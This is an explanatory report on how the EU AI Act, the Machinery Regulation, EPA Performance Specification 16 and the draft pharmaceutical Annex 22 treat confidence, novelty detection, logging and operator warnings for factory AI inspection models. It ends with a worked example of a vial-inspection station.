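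The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A factory model is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water.

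In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what a safety component is. A model counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, automation or performance optimisation. The shaver station, which looks for smudged print, is clearly outside the definition. A camera that checks brake castings for cracks is harder to classify, because a missed crack could injure a driver but the camera is part of the production line, not the car. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. The final version may settle such cases.

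The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no factory model has to meet these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. A supplier can keep selling a design that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

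Suppliers of AI systems of every kind, and the companies that use them, must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who work with these systems. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and under the law's current wording nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Teaching operators what makes the novelty score rise would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

### What Articles 13 to 15 require

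The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the supplier's instructions to state the expected accuracy, the measures used to express it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data. Buyers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It also requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the supplier may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans.

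None of the three articles mentions a confidence score, a novelty check or a flag, but a lawyer could argue that they require some such indicator. If a model labels a crack "scratch, 98%", the operator has no way to detect the unexpected performance, so it is hard to call the oversight effective. A supplier could reply that the manual already warns of lower accuracy on new types of defect, as Article 13 requires. But that warning doesn't help the operator identify the one casting in 200 to which it applies. The technical standards that will support the Act, which are late, could resolve the question.

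High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, for at least six months according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. A separate international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was a draft when DIN, the German standards body, listed it in December 2025.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the duty concerning over-reliance. They argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The experiments on displayed confidence support their argument, since telling people that an AI was overconfident did not significantly improve their decisions.

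### Robots and other machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A few of its provisions apply to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy. Such a machine must communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what it is going to do and why. Its software must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning need an independent assessment. It is debatable whether this covers a model that engineers freeze after training, as they do with most inspection models.

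A robot that announces "moving to bin 2 because bin 1 is empty" would meet the communication requirement without indicating that the object in its gripper is unlike anything in its training data.

Until July 2026, Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Omnibus ended this direct application to avoid overlapping rules. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, also let manufacturers rely on the AI Act's technical standards until the machinery rules have their own. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects that, in principle, manufacturers will not need separate assessments under the two laws.

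The change matters for a model that stops a robot arm when it detects a hand, because that model clearly has a safety function. It matters less for equipment under other laws, such as pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, which remain in the part of Annex I to which the AI Act applies more fully. If a mill used a model to protect its digester from excess pressure, Articles 13 to 15 could apply directly.

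### An emissions rule with a tested range

The most specific rule in force covers software that some American plants use to estimate the pollution leaving a chimney from readings such as temperature and fuel flow, without measuring it directly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule for these soft sensors took effect on 24 April 2009, before any of these laws, and does not use the term "AI". The current requirements are in EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), which the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still listed in August 2026.

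Before certification, the plant must define a minimum and maximum for each input, called the operating envelope, and support it with data or engineering calculations. Without that support, the envelope is limited to the range of inputs that occurred during the certification test. The plant must also have a plan to detect readings outside the envelope and notify the operator. Estimates made from such readings are unacceptable as proof that the plant met its emission limit, so the operator doesn't have to decide whether to believe the warning. Under the rule, a working sensor counts as "defective" when it reads outside the envelope, because nobody has validated the model there.

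An envelope is a crude novelty detector because it misses unusual combinations of individually normal readings, such as the high temperature with low pressure described earlier. A second requirement may catch some of these cases. The plant must check its sensors at least once a day, and it may use a small model that compares the readings with each other. But the plant may choose a simpler check, and a fault that begins just after the daily check could go unnoticed until the next one.

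EPA also limits the model's error. The plant has to compare the model's estimates with direct measurements in at least nine test runs, spread over low, medium and high load, and calculate

relative accuracy = (|d| + |cc|) / average measured value, where cc = t × S/√n

Here d is the average difference between estimate and measurement, S is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of runs, and t comes from a statistical table. Suppose nine runs have an average measured value of 120 parts per million, an average difference of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. With t = 2.306, cc is about 3.1 and the result is 6.7%, which passes the 10% limit for concentrations above 100 parts per million. If the standard deviation were 12, the result would be 11.9% and the model would fail, although its average error was the same. (Despite its name, a lower relative accuracy is better.)

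Models used to prove continual compliance need at least 27 runs and must pass further statistical tests. After certification, the plant runs a shorter comparison every quarter and a longer one every year, and can run fewer if the model keeps passing. It must also recertify the model after a change that could significantly alter emissions, such as new operating modes or an ageing turbine. For example, a plant that tested its model at 80% to 100% of capacity must test it again before relying on it at 50%.

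### Draft rules for medicine makers

Medicine makers in Europe have to follow guidelines on good manufacturing practice, which inspectors use to judge factories. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, drafted for the EU and an international group of medicine inspectorates, would add rules for AI, and it comes closest to describing signals that warn operators of unfamiliar inputs. The public consultation ended in October 2025 and produced about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Summary notes* (2026). The agency then held a workshop with outside experts in the summer of 2026. The text was still a draft in November, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

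The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Four of its provisions concern uncertainty:

- During testing, the system should log the model's confidence for each result, where applicable.
- The model should have a threshold so that it gives results only when suitable. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided".
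- Staff should describe in advance the inputs that the model is meant to handle, including rare variations.
- Once the model is in use, the plant should regularly monitor whether inputs still fit that description, with defined measures of drift.

These provisions are limited. The logging requirement applies to testing, so a plant could meet it without storing any confidence scores during production. Returning "undecided" is only a point to consider, and the provisions set no threshold for it. A rule based on low confidence would also miss an unfamiliar vial that the model classifies as good with high confidence. Monitoring the inputs might detect a batch of such vials, but a weekly check of averages would be unlikely to detect a single one.

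The draft also excludes models that may give different outputs for identical inputs. This could rule out Monte Carlo dropout unless the supplier fixes the method's random choices. An ensemble of fixed networks avoids the problem because it always gives the same output for the same input.

A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The plant then has to define that person's responsibility, keep records, and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output.

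Reviewing AI outputs one at a time can miss a pattern of errors, as the consultant Sachin Bhandari explains in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's AI tool classified the risk of production incidents, and the quality team approved each result. The tool had been trained on data from a factory making sterile products but was also used at a packaging site. There it did not find words such as "sterile" and rated every incident low or medium, although some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible on its own, and the team noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results by site. A novelty score might have flagged the packaging reports on the first day.

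### Voluntary standards and guidance

Functional safety is the engineering of systems, such as emergency stops, that must work when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes methods for using AI inside a safety function and for using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls. The second arrangement resembles the local safety check in Google's cooling system. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

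Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to change that. Part 1 is to contain requirements, and Part 3 examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defines terms, reviews methods of estimating uncertainty in machine learning, and gives guidance and requirements for using them. A consortium wrote the document with help from Fraunhofer IESE, and it is free of charge. A supplier has to follow it only if a contract or another rule refers to it.

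Cyber-security agencies have also given advice on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. On 3 December 2025, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance, which is not binding, lists process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks for operators of critical infrastructure.

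The table compares the four sets of rules that bind companies or probably soon will.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Logging | Telling the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | no explicit duty | automatic logs | general duty to make output interpretable |
| Machinery Regulation | applies from January 2027, further AI requirements due by August 2028 | no explicit duty | data on safety-related decisions | planned actions and reasons, for some machines |
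| Performance Specification 16 | in force | required, for each input's range | permanent record of estimates | required |
| Annex 22 | draft | regular monitoring of inputs | confidence scores during testing | "undecided" result to be considered |

### One inspection station under these rules

Suppose the supplier of the casting station adapts it to check 10,000 glass vials of an injectable medicine per shift. The model labels each vial "good", "crack" or "particle". A robot arm removes rejected vials, and a separate model stops the arm when it detects a hand. Suppose also that Annex 22 becomes final without changes and that the new machinery requirements apply.

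The supplier would have to give the inspection model a confidence threshold and, unless the plant had good reasons against it, an "undecided" result. The station would need a drift measure, such as the distance between the last hour's images and the training data. The hand-detection model would probably need an independent assessment and a record of its safety-related decisions. No rule prescribes how the warning should look, so the supplier could use the yellow "out of specification" symbol from NE 107 or a status code in OPC UA.

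The documents would describe the vial sizes, glass suppliers, fill levels and lighting that the model can handle, along with rare variations. They would also include the test plan, the accuracy required for each group of vials, and evidence that the model met it. The medicine maker has to hold and review these documents even if an outside supplier trained the model. A new type of glass would count as a change, and the plant would have to assess whether to test the model again.

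Operators would need to know what "undecided" means, where the vial goes and who makes the final decision. If the plant relied on the operators' reviews to justify less testing, it would also have to monitor how consistent they were, for example by adding vials with known cracks.

If the same camera went back to inspecting castings for scratches, nearly all the duties concerning the inspection model would no longer apply. The plant would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, and the robot arm would still have to be safe.

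Even in the medicine plant, no rule would set how well the warning itself must work. One novelty detector might catch 45 of 50 unfamiliar vials and another only 6, and the plant could use either to measure drift without breaking a numerical limit. The draft requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but it doesn't explain how to count undecided results. If the model classifies 80 of 100 cracked vials and gets 76 right, it has caught 95% of those it judged but 76% of the total. If human inspectors used to catch 90%, the model passes only if the undecided vials are left out of the count.

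The numerical limits in EPA's rule apply to the accuracy of the emission estimate. The rule's warning needs no numerical limit because checking whether a reading is within a range is simple arithmetic. Images have no such range, so the supplier and the plant have to agree on a standard themselves.

A purchase contract could require the detector to catch at least 45 of 50 planted unfamiliar parts and wrongly flag no more than 0.5% of familiar ones, a limit chosen to suit the alarm-rate targets. Because 50 parts is a small sample, a detector that catches 45 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The contract should also state who chooses the planted parts, because a supplier who knows them in advance could tune the detector to find them.
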